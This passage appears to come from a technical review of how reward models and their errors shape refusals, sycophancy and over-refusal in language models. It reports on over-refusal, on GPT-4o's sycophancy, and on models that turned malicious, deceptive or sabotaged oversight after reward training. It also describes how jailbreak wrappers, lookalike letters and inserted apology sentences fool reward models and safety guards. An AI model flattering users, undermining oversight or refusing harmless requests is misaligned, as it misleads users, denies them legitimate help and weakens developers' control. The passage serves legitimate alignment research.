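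The coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' regression table, added together, show that people with malicious motives minded a plain refusal somewhat less than people with harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly conclude that refusals annoy people with malicious motives more, because of a flaw in their regression. It includes a term for whether the assistant did the right thing (answering the harmless request or refusing the malicious one), but the motive and the response already determine that. The regression therefore has eleven coefficients for ten combinations of motive and response, so the individual coefficients have no unique values and only their sums can be interpreted.

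The study's prompts include questions about the benefits of a balanced diet and how to light a fire without matches, and the researchers screened every response for harmful content. Many developers would want an assistant to answer most of these questions whatever the user's motive, so the study doesn't show that users would reward instructions for a serious crime. The participants were also playing a role, and nobody could check how well they kept to it.

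The study does show that user satisfaction is a poor guide to when a model should refuse, because users mark down every kind of refusal, including the ones a developer wants. Training on users' approval, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, therefore discourages refusals in general. Instructions to paid contractors can have the same effect, as when OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first.

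### How reward models score the same five responses

Zheng and colleagues also had five open reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rate the five kinds of response. They used 45 neutral prompts of their own and 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of prompts that look harmful but become harmless in the right context. Each prompt came with no motive, a harmless one or a malicious one.

On the neutral prompts, most reward models ranked full and partial compliance highest unless the motive was malicious, in which case they ranked direct and explained refusals highest. So these reward models respond to a stated purpose, as the language models in the Tech Against Terrorism test did. On the CASE-Bench prompts, the reward models disagreed. QRM-Gemma and a reward model from the Tülu family ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Two developers training the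 same policy on the same prompts could teach it opposite decisions by picking different reward models from one leaderboard.

Reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four refusal strategies, under every condition, although users liked it best. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the finding that reward models favoured partial compliance when the motive was harmless. When the motive was malicious, several reward models ranked direct refusal first, although users liked it least. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom used partial compliance, and they think the reward models partly explain this. That's plausible, but they didn't train any model on these rewards, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the commercial models' rewards behave like the open ones.

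The low scores for partial compliance are an error if the aim is to please users. But the study defines partial compliance as looking cooperative while being deliberately vague, and a developer who wants an honest assistant has good reason to give that a low score. Safe completions, which help as far as safety allows, can be open about what they leave out.

### Scores that change when the meaning does not

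In the study of refusal styles, people could reasonably disagree about the right ranking. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem with reWordBench, which takes RewardBench pairs whose better response is already known and changes only their form. The same response should still be better after the change.

reWordBench has 28 such changes. Some are templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, speech turned into text, or letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. Each of the rest targets a single subject. In mathematics, for example, every correct answer in the original data is in a box and every wrong one follows a heading, and the benchmark swaps the two formats. In Python code, it adds the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the faulty one.

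Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models. These are the results for three of them, as the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after each change:

| Change | Skywork Reward Llama 8B | Skywork Reward Gemma 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91 → 87 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
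| Lookalike letters | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Swapped answer format | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Misleading code comments | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Random guessing would score 50%. When letters are replaced with lookalikes that a human reader can't tell from the originals, all three models fall most of the way to that level. When the code has misleading comments, they score below 50%, which means the comments influence them more than the code does. The results with the swapped format suggest that part of a high RewardBench score comes from recognising how correct answers are laid out.

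Paraphrasing is the change most relevant to rewording, and it lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points for these three models. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand, so some of the loss may come from changes in meaning. Changes in meaning can't explain the loss from lookalike letters. A model's accuracy on the unmodified pairs also doesn't show how accurate it will be on modified ones. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that scored best on the unmodified pairs was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes.

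Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models on RewardBench's unsafe requests, where the model should rank the refusal higher, after placing each request inside one of four well-known jailbreak prompts. Seven of the models lost at most 14 points and sometimes improved. The other three did much worse under some of the prompts. Self-taught Evaluator 70B, from Meta, ranked the refusal higher for 91% of plain requests but for only 8% and 12% under two of the jailbreaks. InternLM2 20B fell from 87% to 32% under one jailbreak and was unaffected by another.

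The seven good results may overstate how good those models are, however. This part of the test leaves out RewardBench's harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, so a reward model that treated any elaborate role-play as a reason to refuse would score very well. A policy trained with that reward model would learn to refuse harmless requests too, such as a novelist's request for help with a scene.

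A change in reward scores can matter even when the ranking of responses stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that raw rewards often shifted a lot after changes that barely affected accuracy. If both responses' scores shift by the same amount, the policy is unaffected, but if the gap between them shrinks, the policy will favor the higher-scoring response less strongly. In the earlier toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, halving the gap would cut the refusal rate from 65% to 40% without changing the measured accuracy.

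Wu and colleagues also tried to train the fault away. They paraphrased each response $y$ in the training data to get a second version $\tilde{y}$, and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human score and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. This made the reward model more robust to most of the other changes as well, even though it had only seen paraphrases. On RewardBench's difficult conversations, the average loss fell from 16.6 points to 8.7.

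The results for safety are weaker. The new reward model was more consistent, losing an average of 5.8 points of accuracy when the pairs were modified, down from 9.2, but it was wrong more often. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9% on the original safety pairs and from 75.3% to 73.1% on the modified ones. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because their training data included no explicit safety examples. Their method also paraphrases responses instead of prompts. Paraphrasing responses worked better in early trials, but it doesn't directly train the reward model to treat two wordings of a request alike.

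### Biases that nobody chose

A benchmark of pairs can reveal only faults that someone thought to test for. Christian and colleagues looked for unexpected faults by scoring every possible answer, which is feasible if an answer is a single token. They gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model assigned to every token in its vocabulary. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

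Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different scores. The one built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and put fragments of computer code near the bottom. Both also gave ordinary words for minority groups some of their lowest scores, alongside insults or broken code. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score.

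A low score for a group's name isn't automatically a bias, since a group is an odd answer to the question. "Jews" was also among the lowest-scoring short answers when the question was about the worst thing ever, and a developer would want a low score there. A comparison with human opinion gives better evidence. On EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts, about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices. They ranked "Black people" about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among users and 5,913th among the reward models.

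A gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain by the website's users being an unrepresentative sample, or by their having seen pictures as well as words. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of groups appear mostly in the rejected responses of safety data, so the reward model learns to give low scores to the name as well as the abuse. If they are right, a policy trained on such a reward would tend to avoid mentioning these groups at all. Refusal rates on ToxiGen similarly varied with the group mentioned, but nobody has shown a causal link, and the ToxiGen prompts name the group in the question, not in the answer.

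The reward models also often disagreed with the website's users and with each other, although all were highly ranked and trained for much the same purpose. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how similar two rankings are by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between humans and reward models, which means that they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Between two reward models it averaged 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

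Christian and colleagues then compared how reward models rank tokens as answers to questions about "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". If a model had one consistent scale of value, one ranking should be roughly the reverse of the other. Instead, many tokens scored badly for both questions, and a few scored well for both, including noncommittal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible". When the researchers searched for longer high-scoring answers, they again found some that called the question subjective, especially for the negative question. A reward model that scores evasive answers highly whatever the user asks is a plausible source of unnecessary refusals, although hedging is a natural response to a question about the worst thing in the world.

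Two other patterns were less consistent across models. With positive questions, the rewards for good and very good words differed more than the rewards for bad and very bad words in eight or nine of the ten models. With the negative question, this pattern reversed on average, but the reversal appeared in only five of the ten models. Common words also received higher rewards than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this held in two, five or eight of the models, depending on the question.

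All of these results come from answers of one or a few words, but reward models train on whole responses. A strange score for a single token may never affect a policy, because the drift penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reference model would write. The tests show what a reward model has learned along with people's preferences, but not how much of it carries over into an assistant's behaviour.

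### What a reward model keeps from its base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that some of a reward model's preferences came from the language model it was built on. The 2025 data were inconclusive on this point because the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how reward models ranked tokens, but most of that effect disappeared once the analysis included each model's rank on RewardBench.

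In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data with identical settings. They measured values using two word lists from psychology, one for agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and one for communion, or ties to other people ("love", "friends").

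At the start of training, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based one, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others with that much data. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a training method that deliberately preserves some of the original language model, so the amount of data isn't the only difference.

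To trace the gap back further, the researchers compared the language models' own probabilities. They applied the implicit reward formula to two unrelated models, which gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This raised a practical problem. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while a token that rises from 5% to 50% has one of only 2.3, although just the second change would ever be noticeable. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the log ratio by the average probability under the two models:

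$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama. On this measure, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens and "Love" the second lowest, after a piece of formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the small models as they stood before instruction tuning.

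None of this concerns refusals directly, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is fairly harmless. But a base model was also trained on a lot of text about drugs, weapons and sex, and it would be surprising if it passed on only its leanings about values. Such inheritance could help explain why refusal rates are similar within a model family, a similarity that Al Hasan and Biswas attributed to post-training.

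### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A scorer can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but fails elsewhere. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut involving refusals when they studied safety guards, classifiers that read a prompt and a response and label the response as harmful or not.

The problem starts in the training data, where harmless responses to dangerous prompts often come from models with safety training, which refuse, and harmful ones from models without it, which don't. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data can get nearly all of these examples right by looking for an apology.

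Feng and colleagues tested whether guards do this by inserting a refusal sentence at the beginning of 282 harmful responses, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they inserted three sentences that didn't refuse anything, such as a fact about Paris.

| Guard | Verdicts changed by a refusal sentence | Verdicts changed by a control sentence |
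|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The figure for WildGuard understates the problem. WildGuard detected only 67.4% of the harmful responses without a refusal sentence, and adding one made it miss more than half of those.

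The first three guards were trained on the two lopsided datasets. The two Nemotron guards were trained on the Aegis2 dataset or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that explain, redirect or offer alternatives, which makes an apology a less reliable clue to whether a response is safe. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards differ in other ways. Meta's LlamaGuard3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, whose training data is secret, showed the same weakness, and the smaller version in each family was usually more vulnerable.

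The effect depended on the wording of the inserted sentence. For WildGuard, a fragment that mentioned the user's request without declining it changed no verdicts, a bare statement of inability changed 4.6%, and a full apology with a refusal changed 37.7%. So the guard reacts to the meaning of a refusal, not just to individual words. Qwen3Guard 8B also reports whether a response refuses, and that label changed in only 19% of the cases where the harm verdict did, so the guard isn't simply mistaking the response for a refusal.

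Feng and colleagues treat these guards as external filters, and their experiments don't train any model against a guard's verdicts. In that role, a guard with the shortcut lets some harmful text through but leaves the policy unchanged. Classifiers can also influence training, as the moderation model in STAR-S does by helping select the responses used for training. If that classifier had the shortcut, responses that refuse and then answer anyway would pass the selection, and the language model would learn to imitate them. A reward based on the classifier's score would go further and reinforce adding the apology.

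### Separating the errors

Write $r_{\text{dev}}$ for the reward the developers would assign if they could judge every response themselves, $r_{\text{pref}}$ for the one that best describes the choices of the people they hired, and $r_{\text{fit}}$ for the one the reward model learned. Then

$$r_{\text{fit}} - r_{\text{dev}} = (r_{\text{pref}} - r_{\text{dev}}) + (r_{\text{fit}} - r_{\text{pref}}).$$

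The first bracket is error in the preferences, and the second is error in the fitted model. As before, each reward is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. More comparisons from the same people can shrink the second bracket but not the first, because they only bring the reward model closer to those people's flawed preferences.

reWordBench isolates the second bracket quite well, since no labeller would prefer a different response because of a lookalike letter. The inherited values belong there too, because the two reward models had learned from identical comparisons. The refusal shortcut is also an error of fit, although every label in the data may be correct. Here the missing ingredient is variety, and a million more examples collected in the same way would strengthen the shortcut. The low scores for minority groups could belong in either bracket. Labellers may have rejected responses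 that mentioned these groups in a neutral way, or they may have rejected only abuse and the reward model generalised too far. Without the original data, an outsider can't tell.

The gap between a learned reward and what its designers wanted is harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues compared reward models with users, and the 2025 token study compared them with visitors to a website, but neither group represents a model's developers. The definition of reward misspecification requires comparing a reward model's rankings with its developers' written policy on refusals, and none of the five studies does this.

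A third kind of error affects all three rewards at once, so the equation leaves it out. Each reward scores one response to one prompt, which sometimes provides too little information to judge the response. Suppose that nine in ten people who ask about the lethal dose of a medicine have a harmless reason, and that a full answer is worth 1 to each of them and −15 to the tenth. The average value of answering is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-15) = -0.6$, so refusing everyone is better if a refusal is worth 0. Even if the labellers agreed completely with the developers and the reward model fit their choices exactly, the assistant would still refuse everyone, including the nine in ten with a harmless reason. To do better, the developers would have to change what they score, for example by including earlier messages that help distinguish a nurse from a person in crisis, or by offering the labellers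 a response that serves both.

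## How does an error in the reward become behaviour?

The formula for the best possible policy, given in the first section, shows how far a wrong reward can change what a model does. Suppose again that the model can only refuse a request or answer it. Dividing the formula for refusing by the formula for answering cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{answer} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid x)} \times e^{\Delta(x)/\beta},$$

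where $\Delta(x)$ is the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering. In words, the odds of refusal after training are the odds before training times the exponential of the reward gap over $\beta$.

### Three wordings of one request

Take a harmful request that the developers want the model to refuse. The reference model refuses it 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A user can ask plainly, present the request as research or present it as fiction, and the reward model gives each wording a different gap:

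| Wording | Reward gap | Judges expected to prefer refusal | Refusals after training | Chance that five samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +2 | 88% | 93% | 30% |
| Research | +0.5 | 62% | 40% | 91% |
| Fiction | −0.5 | 38% | 8% | 36% |

For the plain wording, $e^{2/0.5}$ is about 55, so the odds rise from 0.25 to almost 14. The third column comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the last column is $1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$, where $p$ is the refusal rate.

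The reward is misspecified only for the fiction wording, where the reward model ranks answering above refusing. But the tuned model is least consistent on the research wording, where the ranking is correct and the reward gap between refusing and answering is too small to overcome the reference model's tendency to answer. With these numbers, the tuned model refuses more than half the time only if the gap exceeds 0.69, and 99% of the time only if it reaches about 3. So a decision flip or a harmful answer doesn't prove that the reward ranked the responses wrongly.

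The final refusal rate depends as much on the reference model as on the reward. If better imitation examples had raised the reference model's refusal rate on the research wording to 60%, the same gap of 0.5 would have led to 80% refusals instead of 40%.

If the developers lower $\beta$ to 0.1, refusals rise to 97% for the research wording and fall to 0.2% for the fiction wording. The model now flips less on all three wordings, so a developer who measured only flips would call this an improvement, even though the model almost always answers a harmful request worded as fiction.

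### When a few answers score too high

Real training only approximates this optimum. For instance, if the policy never samples a refusal when a request is worded a certain way, there is no refusal for the reward to reinforce. Models also give partial answers, which the earlier example leaves out.

A larger omission is that rewards attach to whole responses. There are many ways to answer a request, and the reward model may score a few of them much too high. Suppose that ordinary answers to the plain wording have a reward of 0 and refusals a reward of 2, as before, but that 1% of the reference model's answers have some feature that earns them a 3 by mistake. The formula then gives:

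| $\beta$ | Refusals | Ordinary answers | Overscored answers | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 61% | 33% | 7% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 0.04% | 69% | 2.68 |

As $\beta$ falls, the average reward keeps rising, but the refusal rate, which the developers care about, rises at first and then collapses. Mild training mostly replaces ordinary answers with refusals, while stronger training replaces refusals with the overscored answers, which were less than 1% of responses at the start. Testing the reward model on typical pairs would probably miss the fault, since it ranks the refusal correctly against 99% of answers.

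### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

Past some point, a policy that scores higher on the learned reward gets worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring this takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

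They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. With $d$ for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

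Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. At any given distance from the starting policy, training with the drift penalty gave no better gold score than training without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. If it holds generally, a large $\beta$ limits both the damage from an error in the reward and the benefit from the parts that are correct.

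These experiments show that optimising too hard causes quality to fall, because the researchers controlled how hard they optimised. But a gold model rather than people judged quality, and the prompts were general instructions, so the experiments don't measure how over-optimisation affects refusals.

Some reward errors do not cause this damage. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. When the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the proxy is too high by the same amount everywhere and so still ranks every response correctly. An error does damage when it favours a particular kind of bad response, such as the overscored answers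 in the table.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length, a common source of inflated scores, did not remove the decline in quality.

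A recent result concerns how hard developers can safely push with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

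where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum is there because $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows more slowly, the developers waste data, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimising. The returns to data are small. Leaving $p$ aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%.

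Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable true reward and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too small a difference to choose between them. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They either picked the highest-scoring of many existing responses or reweighted the responses with the exponential formula, rather than training a policy.

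If the result carries over to refusals, a penalty that suits everyday questions may be too weak for an unusual type of dangerous request with only a few hundred comparisons. Developers usually set one penalty strength, $\beta$, for all prompts, even though their comparisons cover some topics much better than others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing returns.

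### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear to the company by Sunday 27 April, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

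OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

This can happen even when the primary signal has no fault. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the candid reply still scores higher overall, by $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.1$. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but a modest change in weighting can reverse a ranking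 in this way. In the previous section's terms, this is an error in the preferences, and more ratings would not correct it.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the fault partly because none of them measured sycophancy. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained on users' approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the test results are good.

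The explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's post doesn't report retraining the model with everything except the ratings signal, which would be a proper test. It also gives no refusal rates, so it doesn't show whether the update made the model refuse less, as Zheng and colleagues' results would suggest.

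OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In October 2026 Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The reports link long conversations with ChatGPT to several deaths, but they don't show that the conversations caused the deaths, and they don't single out the April update, which was live for less than a week.

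OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Independent evidence also suggests that newer models are less sycophantic. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users in a mental health crisis. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with roughly 2 to 36% for the newest models. Transluce tested the older models through the developer interface, where they may behave differently than they did in the apps. The high rates for Anthropic's and Google's models suggest that OpenAI's ratings signal was at most one source of a wider problem.

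### Graders that reward wrong answers

In the GPT-4o case, the unwanted behaviour was close to what the ratings rewarded. A reward error can also change behaviour on subjects the training did not cover. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o became malicious in unrelated conversations after it was trained to imitate insecure code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reward alone could produce this effect.

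Researchers trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning on code, health, legal and car maintenance questions. A language model with scoring instructions graded the responses, rewarding inaccurate ones in some runs and accurate ones in others. The researchers then asked 44 unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted responses that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. These became more common as training on wrong answers progressed. The runs that rewarded accurate responses serve as a control, so this is good evidence that rewarding wrong answers caused the wider misbehaviour.

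The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini trained without safety data. Safety training made no such difference when the researchers trained GPT-4o to imitate wrong answers instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from responses it writes itself. This is consistent with the odds formula, in which a reward multiplies the probability a response already has.

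A single score contains much less information than an example answer, so Wang and colleagues think the reward may activate something the model has already learned. They looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. Strengthening a component they named the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in models trained to imitate wrong answers. This is evidence that the component helps cause the misbehaviour. The evidence for o3-mini is only correlational. After training on wrong answers, it mentioned other personas more often in its written reasoning, including one from a well-known jailbreak.

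However, a grader designed to reward wrong answers is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Ordinary reward errors may therefore have narrower effects than the main experiment suggests.

In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned how robust the phenomenon is in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to imitate risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to correct the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected the model. Wang and colleagues had corrected it similarly quickly, with 200 harmless examples.

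Rao and colleagues then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar without changing the meaning and repeated the experiment, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. The lasting protection therefore seems to have come largely from the safe answers' extra length. It is less clear whether the model still recovered quickly. The paper's abstract says the rapid recovery largely disappeared, but the caption of the graph for the corrected data still describes a recovery soon afterwards.

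Rao and colleagues' challenge does not refute Wang and colleagues' main result. They reproduced the initial misalignment, and they tested imitation in one model, without reinforcement learning or graders. They mainly question how easily developers can reverse the effect.

They also tested the model on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The training made the model give harmful answers to innocent questions but mostly didn't change its responses to harmful requests. Apparently, a model can become worse in general without becoming much easier to talk out of a refusal.

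### Six ways to train on the same tasks

Refusals can also weaken when the training material is harmless and has nothing to do with safety, as when a company adapts a finished assistant to mathematics or law. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested in January 2026 whether the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, affects how much resistance to jailbreaks the model loses. They adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four other mid-sized models with six objectives and then tried five known jailbreak prompts. These are Llama's average attack success rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

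| Objective | How it trains | After maths data | After legal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates good answers | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 12.3% ± 1.9 |
| DPO | Prefers good answers to bad or unsafe ones | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 12.3% ± 1.8 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Imitates answers after a "safe" or "unsafe" label | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 12.3% ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | Imitates, with some prompts openly requesting a fault | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 11.8% ± 1.7 |
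| ORPO | Combines imitation with a preference for good answers | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.9% ± 1.8 |
| Drift penalty | Imitates, with a penalty for leaving the reference model | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 12.0% ± 1.8 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters little in short runs and a lot in long ones, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO losing the most resistance to attacks. The averages only partly support this. On the maths data, ORPO keeps the most resistance, but supervised fine-tuning comes second, and the drift penalty, which the researchers credit with limiting the loss, comes last. On the legal data, the six objectives are practically the same. The averages include short runs, which may hide differences that appear later. After the longest maths run, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the model trained with ORPO solved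 only 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

The result for the drift penalty is hard to interpret because the penalty's weight was only 0.001 and the formula in the paper subtracts it from the loss, which would reward drifting. The minus sign is probably a misprint, but if the code contained the same error, it could explain the poor result.

Vennemeyer and colleagues assigned the training objectives themselves, so their experiment can show cause, but the objective was not the only difference. DPO and ORPO also used unsafe responses as examples to avoid, while supervised fine-tuning did not. The fairest comparison is between DPO and ORPO, which both train on preferences between safe and unsafe responses, and ORPO's advantage over DPO on the maths data is just outside the margin of error. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that the imitation part of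 ORPO keeps the model anchored while the preference part separates safe responses from unsafe ones, but none of their experiments tests this mechanism.

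## Why do models refuse harmless requests?

Training can also unintentionally teach a model to refuse harmless requests, such as the OR-Bench prompts that some models in the 21-model audit refused. A reward that favours refusal too strongly would have this effect, but a model can learn to over-refuse even from examples that are all labelled correctly. A commercial product can also block a question that its model would have answered.

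### Harmless words that become triggers

Developers teach refusal largely by pairing harmful requests with refusals, yet most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. A developer would object only to the deception, but the training example links the refusal to the whole request, including the phrase "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. The paper calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

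Researchers collected triggers by having GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request in a safety dataset so that only the harmless parts remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally. They then trained models to refuse the original requests and tested them on the triggers. One model, a copy of Llama 3 8B with its safety training removed, refused under 4% of the triggers before the new training and 71% afterwards, even though the training also included ordinary questions with helpful answers.

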